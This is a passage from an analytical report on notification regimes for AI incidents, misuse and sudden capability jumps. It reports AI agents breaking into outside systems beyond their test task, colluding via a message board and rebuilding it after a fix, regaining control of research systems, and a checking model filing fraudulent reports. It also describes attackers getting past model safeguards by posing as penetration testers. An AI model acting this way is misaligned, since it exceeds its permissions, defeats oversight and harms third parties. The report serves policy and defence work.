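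This was much faster than either of OpenAI's notifications, but the Soviet government had known and kept quiet, whereas OpenAI did not know for most of the delay. A legal duty to notify can shorten only the time between learning of an accident and disclosing it. In the Medicare case, that was the 29 days after OpenAI recorded the break-in, just under a third of the total delay.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed a border, or could cross one, in a way that could affect another country's radiological safety. The responsible state must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the countries at risk. Each state also names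 a contact point that is available at all times. A similar arrangement would have avoided the use of a public mailbox in Australia's case.

The convention lists what the state must report, as far as it has the information. Much of the list would also apply to a runaway agent (see the right-hand column).

| Nuclear accident | Possible equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the agent exceeded its limits, and what it did |
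| Facility or activity involved | Developer, model and the test or product |
| Cause and likely development | Known cause, and whether agents are still running |
| Type and quantity of material released | Systems entered, data and credentials taken |
| Weather and water conditions | Connected systems that the agent could reach next |
| Monitoring results | Traces that other victims can search for |
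| Protective measures outside the site | Shutdowns, password changes, repairs |

The convention's record is mixed. More than 120 states have joined, and after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 Japan was in contact with the IAEA from the first day. But the next month South Korea complained that Japan had discharged contaminated water into the sea without telling it first. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments about the cause, and none reported one. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to threaten health, so even if Russia had admitted the release, it could have argued that the convention did not require it to notify anyone.

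That case exposes a weakness in the trigger, which lets the state with the most to hide make the first judgement. Neighbours can measure radiation, which partly makes up for this, because a government that expects them to find out has less to gain from silence. Software incidents are much harder for outsiders to detect or trace. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and still could not identify the model behind them. In Australia, only OpenAI found anything.

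### What prompt notice would have changed

After Chernobyl, a warning on 26 April could have reached most of Europe before the fallout did. Iodine tablets protect the thyroid best when taken before exposure or within a few hours of it. Poland, which had detected the radiation itself, started distributing iodine on 29 April and gave out about 18 million doses. A prompt warning would have let it start earlier and given farmers time to keep cows off contaminated grass. But the worst harm was thousands of thyroid cancers among people who had been children in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, many of whom drank contaminated milk. They needed a warning from their own government, and the convention covers only warnings to other states.

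In the Hugging Face case, too, the most valuable warnings were domestic. Only OpenAI's own alerts came early enough to prevent the break-in, and staff responded to both of the main ones. On 27 June they decided the test could continue. On 5 July they repaired the damage, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents were working together, although colleagues had found the message board eight days earlier. As with Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch, the information did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

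A message to Hugging Face on 11 July might have ended the intrusion a day or two sooner. After 13 July, notice would mainly have spared Hugging Face a week of wondering whether a criminal or a hostile government was behind the attack. It could also have brought expert help. Hugging Face's analysts first tried leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked records of the attack, so the analysts had to run an openly available model on their own machines. Hugging Face's public announcement also helped OpenAI. It came four days before OpenAI found the stolen credentials, so OpenAI's staff had a known break-in to match them with.

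In Australia, the agent had finished before anyone could have sent a message, but prompt notice would have let the government close the security hole up to 83 days sooner, before a criminal found it. Hugging Face might have benefited more. The Medicare break-in and the four cases published in October all took place in June. If OpenAI had detected them within a week or two, it would have had strong grounds to stop the hacking test before the July attack on Hugging Face. But the benefit depends entirely on detection, which a stricter rule about whom to notify would not have provided.

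### Forerunners or ordinary failures

Some security specialists see little new in these break-ins. In eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*, Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular argues that OpenAI should have physically separated its test environment from the internet. Much other evidence supports this view. OpenAI had switched off safeguards, set impossible tasks and let a test run on after an alert, and the Australian portal was outdated. OpenAI also says that its monitoring for public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If this view is right, the remedy is better engineering, and accidents should become rarer as companies learn.

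Others see the attack as an early form of something worse, and OpenAI itself called it a warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that she had expected to find a single agent or a test designed for teams. Instead, 1,200 agents had formed large teams against their instructions. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. According to Financiarul, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests a reason to expect more of this. If a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheat, and training then makes cheating more likely.

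The two views share most of the facts but differ on whether ordinary repairs will hold against agents that look for ways around them. The events of early July are the best evidence that they may not. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training, believing it had fixed the problem, and that two days later the agents rebuilt their message board by a completely different method. An ordinary mechanical fault does not find a way around its repair. However, OpenAI had fixed one flaw without understanding what the agents were doing, so the episode was not a fair test of a thorough repair.

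Lasting loss of control would require agents that people could not shut down, and nothing in 2026 came close. OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. But OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack, so it did not stop it. The attack faded on 12 and 13 July as Hugging Face responded and many agents' runs ended, for reasons METR could not establish. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

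Accidents of this kind are therefore common, and the harm so far has been small. Before these events, Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2030 at about 17 per cent. The break-ins make the first steps of such a catastrophe more believable but provide almost no evidence about the last ones. If thorough repairs work, serious cases should become rarer from late 2026, even as monitoring improves. The latest of the 19 cases, from 6 October, is not encouraging, because a model assigned to check test results tried to submit fraudulent reports about them.

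## Misuse: AI-assisted attacks and biological weapons

OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems without being told to. Criminals and spies now use similar agents to do this deliberately. Warnings are less effective against these attacks than against accidents, because an attacker chooses the target, hides, and tries another method after being caught.

Cyberattacks that use AI are now common, and most do limited harm. Nobody is known to have made a biological weapon with AI's help, but one that worked could kill millions. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated both under a single heading, so its estimate of a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe does not show which of the two the experts feared.

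### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

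The operators picked the targets and left most of the other work to the agents. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and they told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. The agents then searched for weaknesses, broke in, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. In one typical sequence, the agents worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in.

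Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but people kept the most important decisions, such as whether to break in and what to steal. The operators also had to check Claude's output, because it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries. Most of their tools were ordinary security programs that anyone can download, and the main change was that they needed fewer people.

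The account comes from Anthropic, whose product the spies used. It names no victims, and Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. The account also recommends using AI for defence, and Anthropic sells AI for that purpose. Still, the company had little to gain from admitting that the spies had used a simple pretence to get its model to help them.

### The autumn of 2026

A year later, attackers no longer had to build such software themselves. In July 2026 a programmer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, in which specialists attack an organisation's systems with its permission. ARTEX connects to other companies' AI models rather than using its own, and turns a goal written in plain language into tasks for several agents.

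The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, on 13 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), attackers had been using it since at least August, and some had gained privileged access to a network within three hours of targeting it. They mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. The Flash models showed no visible resistance when users described an attack as a penetration test, a pretence that had also worked on Claude.

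iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists four campaigns.

| Attacker | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | Over 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 systems | At least 162 breached |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | Over 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least 9 breached |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker | Three South Korean banks | Data on about 67,000 people exposed |
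| A South Korean gang (seven arrests) | Over 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen |

IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that the figure of 2,250 counts attempts to sign in. Some coverage treated it as a count of successful break-ins. The known success rates in the first two rows are about 7 and 4.5 per cent. Human hackers might have given up at those rates, but an attacker with inexpensive agents loses very little when an attempt fails.

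Official figures do not show what share of the autumn's attacks used AI. American and British agencies described AI-assisted incidents but gave no total, and Japan gave a total that did not separate out the attacks involving AI.

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-driven cyberattacks since September. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that the centre had recorded "several" incidents involving autonomous testing tools, some of which disrupted the victims' operations. The attackers used no new vulnerabilities. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports that they had become faster and more persistent at low cost, and that they relied on cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The American cybersecurity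 agency CISA said much the same on 30 November. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the agency had responded to "numerous" incidents but did not say how many.

The most striking numbers come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, gives the privacy regulator's count as 2,094 reports between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. The regulator received 830 of the 2,094 in the first 16 days of October. At the spring rate of just under 200 a month, it would have received about 105 in that time, so roughly seven in eight of the October reports were above that rate.

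Many of the Japanese breaches probably involved AI, but the rise in breaches does not measure AI's contribution. It can overstate that contribution, because one break-in at a cloud provider can produce reports from many of its customers. It can also understate the use of AI, since criminals who would have attacked anyway may have switched to AI without adding to the total.

Security companies saw a smaller and less even rise. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 firms, many of which put October's increase at 30 to 100 per cent. If so, about a quarter to a half of that month's incidents were additional. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase over the previous October, and at Rapid7 total incidents rose by 41 per cent while severe incidents stayed level. This suggests that ordinary break-ins became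 much more common but severe ones did not, although firms that turned victims away cannot have counted every case.

On 5 December the FBI warned more broadly of AI-assisted campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, which it had observed since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* connects the warning with recent intrusions into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Agriculture Department. American officials reportedly suspect hackers affiliated with China and believe they used ARTEX. The agencies have not confirmed this publicly, and China denies it.

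The largest single loss of the autumn was the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which the FBI blames on North Korea. Reuters mentions the theft alongside the AI-assisted attacks but doesn't say that the thieves used AI. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, a loss of that size would count as severe but not catastrophic. Ordinary losses add up to more, with malicious cyber activity of all kinds costing British organisations almost $20 billion a year, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

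### How much AI helps with biological weapons

Biological attacks by non-state actors have been rare, and the known ones have killed few people. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The main question about AI is whether it can give more people the skill to carry out a deadly biological attack, which Aum lacked.

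In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. Failing to rule this out is weaker than finding that the models would help, but the safeguards were a sensible precaution given how much harm an error could do.

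In Anthropic's May 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4, small groups of people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections. OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT agent that July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

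Turning a written plan into a weapon still takes practical laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks resembling work with viruses over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

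This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people succeeded that even a doubling, from five to ten, could easily have been due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI lowered the success rate) to 2.62.

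The main dispute is over which barrier to making biological weapons matters most. If it is knowledge, AI has already lowered it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests practical laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. If the barrier is manual skill, written advice may do little. Novices may also not know what to ask, in which case a better model could help by identifying mistakes they haven't asked about.

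None of these results shows conclusively how much the far stronger models of late 2026 could help. Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The trials also focus on novices. Trained biologists might use the help more effectively, although they need less of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk tried to estimate the danger from such abilities. Its median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do so before 2030, but o3 had probably reached that level by the time the study came out. Two measures that are not notifications, compulsory screening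 of orders for synthetic DNA and strong safeguards on AI models, would together bring the estimate back down to 0.4 per cent.

### Common losses and rare epidemics

On those estimates, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Most levels of Wisakanto and colleagues' scale imply a value of $10 million per death. At that rate, 1,200 deaths equal $12 billion, which is less than Britain alone loses to cyberattacks of every kind.

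But 100,000 deaths is the minimum. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites over seven million deaths from COVID-19 and an estimate that a pathogen escaping from a laboratory could kill tens of millions. If AI added only 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic as deadly as COVID-19, the expected loss would be 7,000 deaths a year, or $70 billion at the same rate. The biological danger therefore probably has the larger expected loss, even though most years would pass without an attack. That conclusion depends on a small probability that nobody can check against past cases.

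Cyberattacks could also become much deadlier. Britain and the EU blame Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people in winter. The NCSC expects AI-assisted attacks on British infrastructure by 2028. But engineers can usually restore power, and monthly figures will show whether the danger from cyberattacks is growing, whereas the first clear evidence of a growing danger from biological weapons might be an epidemic.

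### What warnings can do against an attacker

Warnings often come too late for the organisation already under attack. Elastic, a software company, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert may take seconds while the decision to switch off an important system takes an hour. CISA advises organisations to agree in advance who may make that decision. This takes little effort and would make every later alert more useful.

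Victims also need experts to help them, and more warnings would not have relieved the shortage of experts in autumn 2026. Mandiant, Google's security company, said then that firms like it were turning down most of the organisations that asked for help, according to Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, rejected as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year.

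The next target has more to gain from a warning. Suppose an attacker breaks into 200 organisations at an even pace over four weeks. If a warning after one week led half of the remaining targets to protect themselves, it would prevent 75 of the 200 break-ins. If AI agents attacked all 200 on the same day, the warning would come too late to prevent any. In Britain, the NCSC's Early Warning service already sends such warnings, and it told 8,500 organisations of suspected break-ins in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026).

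Developers can also close attackers' accounts. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But banned users can switch to open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers, so the developer has no account to close. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that these models were approaching the hacking ability of the leading commercial ones. Some attackers also use stolen accounts. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents searching for other people's credentials for commercial AI models, which the attackers used to run more searches.

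The effect of account closures therefore depends on three shares:

share of attacks stopped = share using monitored models × share detected × share of attackers who do not find a substitute

If each share were a half, closures would stop one attack in eight. The last share can be small, as ARTEX shows. Its author withdrew it on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

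AI developers have good reason to compare evidence of attacks, because each may see only part of one. The spies of 2025 gave Claude tasks that each looked harmless, and an attacker could also spread the tasks among several developers' models. The attacker who targeted the South Korean banks already combined ARTEX with Claude Code.

A biological attack might allow much more time for a warning, because the attacker has to acquire materials and learn to use them. The first sign could be a conversation with an AI model. Ortega proposes that developers write a "national security case" arguing that a model poses no unacceptable danger before they release it, and that they tell the government within 24 hours of discovering anything that weakens the argument. A developer that discovered a novice had got past its model's biological safeguards would have to report it, even if no harm followed. If the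 novice used an open-weight model at home, the developer wouldn't see the conversation and would have nothing to report.

### Private and public warnings

Over ten days in September 2025, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, privately warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its report in November. A private warning can include details that would help the attacker if published, and it gives investigators time to watch before the attacker notices. But it reaches only the victims that somebody has identified.

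NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) notes that the FBI marked its public alert of 13 November for sharing without restriction. Unlike Anthropic's public report, the alert included technical traces that organisations could look for in their own records. Attackers could read the list and move to new servers, but organisations could still use the old traces to find break-ins that had already happened. The alert's main weakness was that it came about three months after the first known attacks.

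Publicity can also help attackers. Anthropic's report revealed that posing as a security tester had worked. Later attackers used the same pretence, though they could easily have thought of it without the report, since ARTEX was a testing program. A more serious risk is that attackers learn what gives them away. Their agents currently favour speed over stealth, so Ireland's cybersecurity centre recommends using decoys to catch them. Once enough attackers have lost access that way, some will tell their agents to slow down.

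Whether to publish a warning depends largely on what it reveals. Attackers learn nothing new from advice to replace weak passwords, and it may help thousands of organisations that no agency could contact one by one. Details of an unrepaired flaw, however, could help attackers. In October 2026 researchers used AI to find old vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, and some European governments took sites offline. If AI agents can exploit a flaw within hours, the details should stay private until a repair is ready.

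Private warnings are usually better for biological misuse, because the developer, the police, health authorities and companies that sell synthetic DNA could act on them, while the public could do little. Announcing that a particular model had helped someone towards a weapon would also send others to that model. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims, so developers' practice in 2025 of publishing their conclusions but withholding the dangerous details was a reasonable compromise. After an attack, public warnings become the better choice, because people need to know how to avoid infection.

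### What rival governments have in common

Governments have the most to gain from cooperating against attacks that could hurt them all. An epidemic started by a terrorist group in one country would soon reach that country's rivals, so even hostile governments have reason to warn each other. In May 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

Espionage is different because one government's loss is the other's gain. The United States and China both spy through computer networks, and neither will warn the other about its own operations. If Anthropic had sent its September 2025 findings to the Chinese government, it would have warned the attackers' sponsor.

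Crime falls between the two. Chinese espionage groups and a South Korean gang used the same program, ARTEX, within a few months, so a measure against it would hinder both. A government may also tolerate criminals who rob only foreigners, or commit the robbery itself, if the FBI is right about Binance. China's embassy responded to the suspicions about the American breaches by calling for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity. Such rules could cover criminals quite easily, but investigators often need weeks to tell whether an attacker is a criminal or a spy.

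Chinese help would be particularly useful because attackers prefer Chinese models. When they rent a model directly from DeepSeek, only DeepSeek can see the requests and close the account. DeepSeek could read the FBI's public alert, so a private message would be worth sending only if it added something, such as which accounts to close. The FBI would hesitate to share that with China because it suspects the Chinese government of employing some of the users.

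## Sudden capability jumps: the cryptography findings of December 2026

The spies and criminals of autumn 2026 mostly exploited old vulnerabilities and stolen passwords. During the same months, researchers at two AI companies found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects much of the internet. No attack using them has come to light. Companies and governments therefore had time to act before any harm occurred, unlike the victims of OpenAI's agents.

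### Who heard first

Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It also lets a computer check that a bank's website or a software update is genuine. Gongora's *Digital security* explains that it relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in reverse. Multiplying two very large prime numbers is quick, but working out the primes from the result would take an ordinary computer an impractically long time. RSA, a widely used method, depends on this difficulty. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer could find the primes far faster. No such machine exists yet, but governments have begun to replace the vulnerable methods with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on other mathematical problems.

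In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency. They did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods, give the exact dates of discovery or say whether both companies had found the same weaknesses.

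VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the private talks back to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The NSA makes and breaks codes, and CAISI tests AI models. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei does not name the sources. If the account is right, the government knew some of this three to six months before the public did.

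The findings first became public on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA calling the discoveries a "significant threat".

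Britain confirmed the news a day later. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, but would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, Whitehouse also called it unexpected but broadly within the scenarios his agency had considered.

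### A different finding, published days earlier

On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. An unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. Anthropic showed the results to the US government and outside cryptographers before publishing.

The timing caused confusion. Matishak and Martin could not tell on 2 December whether the agencies' warning referred to the lattice research. Whitehouse said the next day that the two were "not in the same ballpark", and the joint statement of 5 December confirmed that they were unrelated. The undisclosed weaknesses are in older cryptography, while the lattice research concerns the methods meant to replace it. A company that confused the two might have chosen the worst response and stopped replacing its old cryptography.

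The lattice attack is also far from practical use. In Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University says running it would take unrealistic computing resources. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan says Anthropic found no improved attack on the standards themselves. Anthropic still reported somewhat less long-term confidence in the mathematics behind them.

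Within a week, Anthropic published one set of findings in full and withheld the other. This was sensible because outside cryptographers can check and improve a theoretical attack that nobody can carry out, while details of a weakness in working systems would mostly help attackers until the owners replace those systems.

### Advice without an explanation

In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several older methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies, but did not describe any of them as broken. For equipment that could not yet change, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, operators should also inventory the cryptography they use, write the new standards into their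 contracts, and make sure that systems can switch algorithms again later. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) gives similar advice about switching algorithms, because cryptography is now developing faster than usual.

Outsiders tried to work out the secret from such clues. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the security company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him but he could not share details. He then told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, another common method, was affected. The Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA. They could both be right, because a discovery can make a code easier to attack without making an attack practical. The NSA's stopgap also suggests that RSA has not been completely broken, though the agency might have chosen its advice to hide which method is affected.

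Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's price fell sharply. The fear was understandable, because Bitcoin relies on elliptic curve signatures to prove ownership. But most traders presumably knew no more than anyone else, so the fall is evidence that they were alarmed, not that the cryptography had been broken.

Acting before an attack is possible makes sense because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows how much they could read:

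years of messages exposed = years they must stay secret + years to replace the cryptography − years until an attack is possible

Suppose messages must stay secret for ten years, replacing the encryption takes four, and an attack becomes possible in eight. Six years' worth of messages would be exposed, including two years' worth already sent. If a warning led the owner to finish the replacement in one year, only three years' worth would be exposed, but no warning can protect messages that spies have already stored.

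The effect of the December warning therefore depends on how fast organisations move. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their change forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its timetable, under which the most important systems should change by about 2031 and the rest by 2035. The difference need not mean the companies know something alarming, because they have fewer old systems than a government and their secrets are unusually attractive to spies. Still, an outsider who cannot see the evidence might reasonably give more weight to what the best-informed organisations are doing than to their reassurances.

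### Mythos and the value of a limited release

Governments had already faced a jump in hacking ability that spring. According to iPress' *Британія попереджає про нову еру кібератак на тлі розвитку штучного інтелекту*, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because people might use it for cyberattacks. British officials warned the operators of energy, water and telecommunications systems about the new risks. On 22 June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to "act swiftly", which the NSA published.

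A limited release lets defenders use an ability that most attackers lack, but only until someone else develops a similar model or steals the first one. Open-weight models were already close behind by July, so this head start probably lasts months rather than years. OpenAI took a similar approach in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and that the company would at first give only trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities.

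Mythos also shows that a single notice at release is not enough. The model first attracted attention for its ability to find and exploit flaws in software. In late July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how researchers had used it to attack cryptography itself. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack threatened systems in use, but an official who had prepared in spring only for the software flaws would have needed a second warning by summer.

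The two warnings require different responses. When an AI finds software flaws, defenders have to make many separate repairs, some in programs that nobody maintains. The cryptographic weaknesses have one main remedy, post-quantum cryptography, which already existed because governments had spent years preparing for quantum computers. According to Whitehouse, about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had this protection. The next jump in capability may involve a danger for which nobody has prepared a remedy.

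### The 2024 plan for disclosing capabilities

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a procedure for such discoveries in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. A dual-use capability could help both attackers and defenders. Security researchers who find a software flaw privately tell someone who can fix it before they tell the public, and the proposal extends this practice to dual-use capabilities. A central coordinator would collect evidence and pass on whatever matters. The table compares the proposed steps with the events of 2026.

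| Step in the proposal | Cryptography findings |
|---|---|
| A finder, such as a developer or outside tester, notices a dangerous ability | Developers' own researchers found it while testing unreleased models |
| The finder reports it to the coordinator, voluntarily or under a legal duty | Developers told the NSA and CAISI |
| The coordinator decides which reports are important | US agencies assessed the findings together with the companies |
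| The coordinator passes important reports to defenders | The US told Britain secretly, and AI companies briefed at least one security company |
| Defenders investigate further and respond | Organisations are replacing older cryptography, which will take years |

The order was much the same, and the system worked reasonably well. The finders recognised what they had, told someone able to judge it, and kept the details secret long enough for the government to prepare advice. The weakest part was probably the choice of which defenders to tell. Briefing Prince was useful because his company protects a large share of the world's websites. But without a known coordinator, a hospital network or a foreign bank has no obvious way to ask for the same information.

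The NSA is also an awkward choice of coordinator because it breaks other countries' codes, so it could gain from keeping a weakness secret. There is no public evidence that it delayed the warning for this reason, and it issued the warning sooner than even the companies had expected. It also has the specialists to assess the findings, and VandeHei calls it the only federal agency able to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. But a coordinator that did no spying would find it easier to persuade other governments that it was sharing everything they needed to protect themselves.

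The procedure also depends on companies being willing to test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic test their models' ability to attack cryptography before releasing them. A company that did not run such tests would have had nothing to report, even if its model had the same ability.

### Indicators that might come earlier

The companies sent their warnings after a model had acquired the ability. Officials would have more time if they could predict a jump, and several measurements might help them do so.

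METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, also tracks time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts the longest horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, with a doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly about software. Suppose officials decide that a model able to do a month's work, about 167 hours, would require special precautions. At that pace they would have about nine and a half months:

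3.6 × log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 9.5

The developer would have such a model for some of those months before releasing it. The trend also doesn't show which abilities will arrive. A model could find a shortcut in cryptography before its general time horizon looked alarming.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, may give an earlier signal. Developers can measure it during the first and usually largest stage of training, before they have turned the model into a product. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), using figures OpenAI released in November, that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI could have seen the change months before it released the resulting models, but outsiders learned of it most of a year after it began, so it was hardly an early warning for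 them. Nobody can predict from a fall in loss that a model will weaken a particular code.

Automating AI research could shorten every other lead time. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, which make up much of the work of improving AI. If automation doubled the speed of that work, an ability that officials expected in a year would arrive in six months. Developers could report how much of their research AI does without close supervision, and how much computing power it uses. But there is no tested way to convert those figures into a date. The limited number of chips available for experiments may also slow progress, even when AI does most of the research.

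| Indicator | Lead time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | About nine months to month-long tasks, if the trend holds | Which abilities will come |
| Pretraining loss | Probably months for the developer, little for outsiders so far | How predicting text becomes a specific ability |
| Automated AI research | Unknown, and likely to shrink | Limits on chips and experiments |
| Results in one field | 18 weeks in the case of cryptography | Fields that nobody tests |

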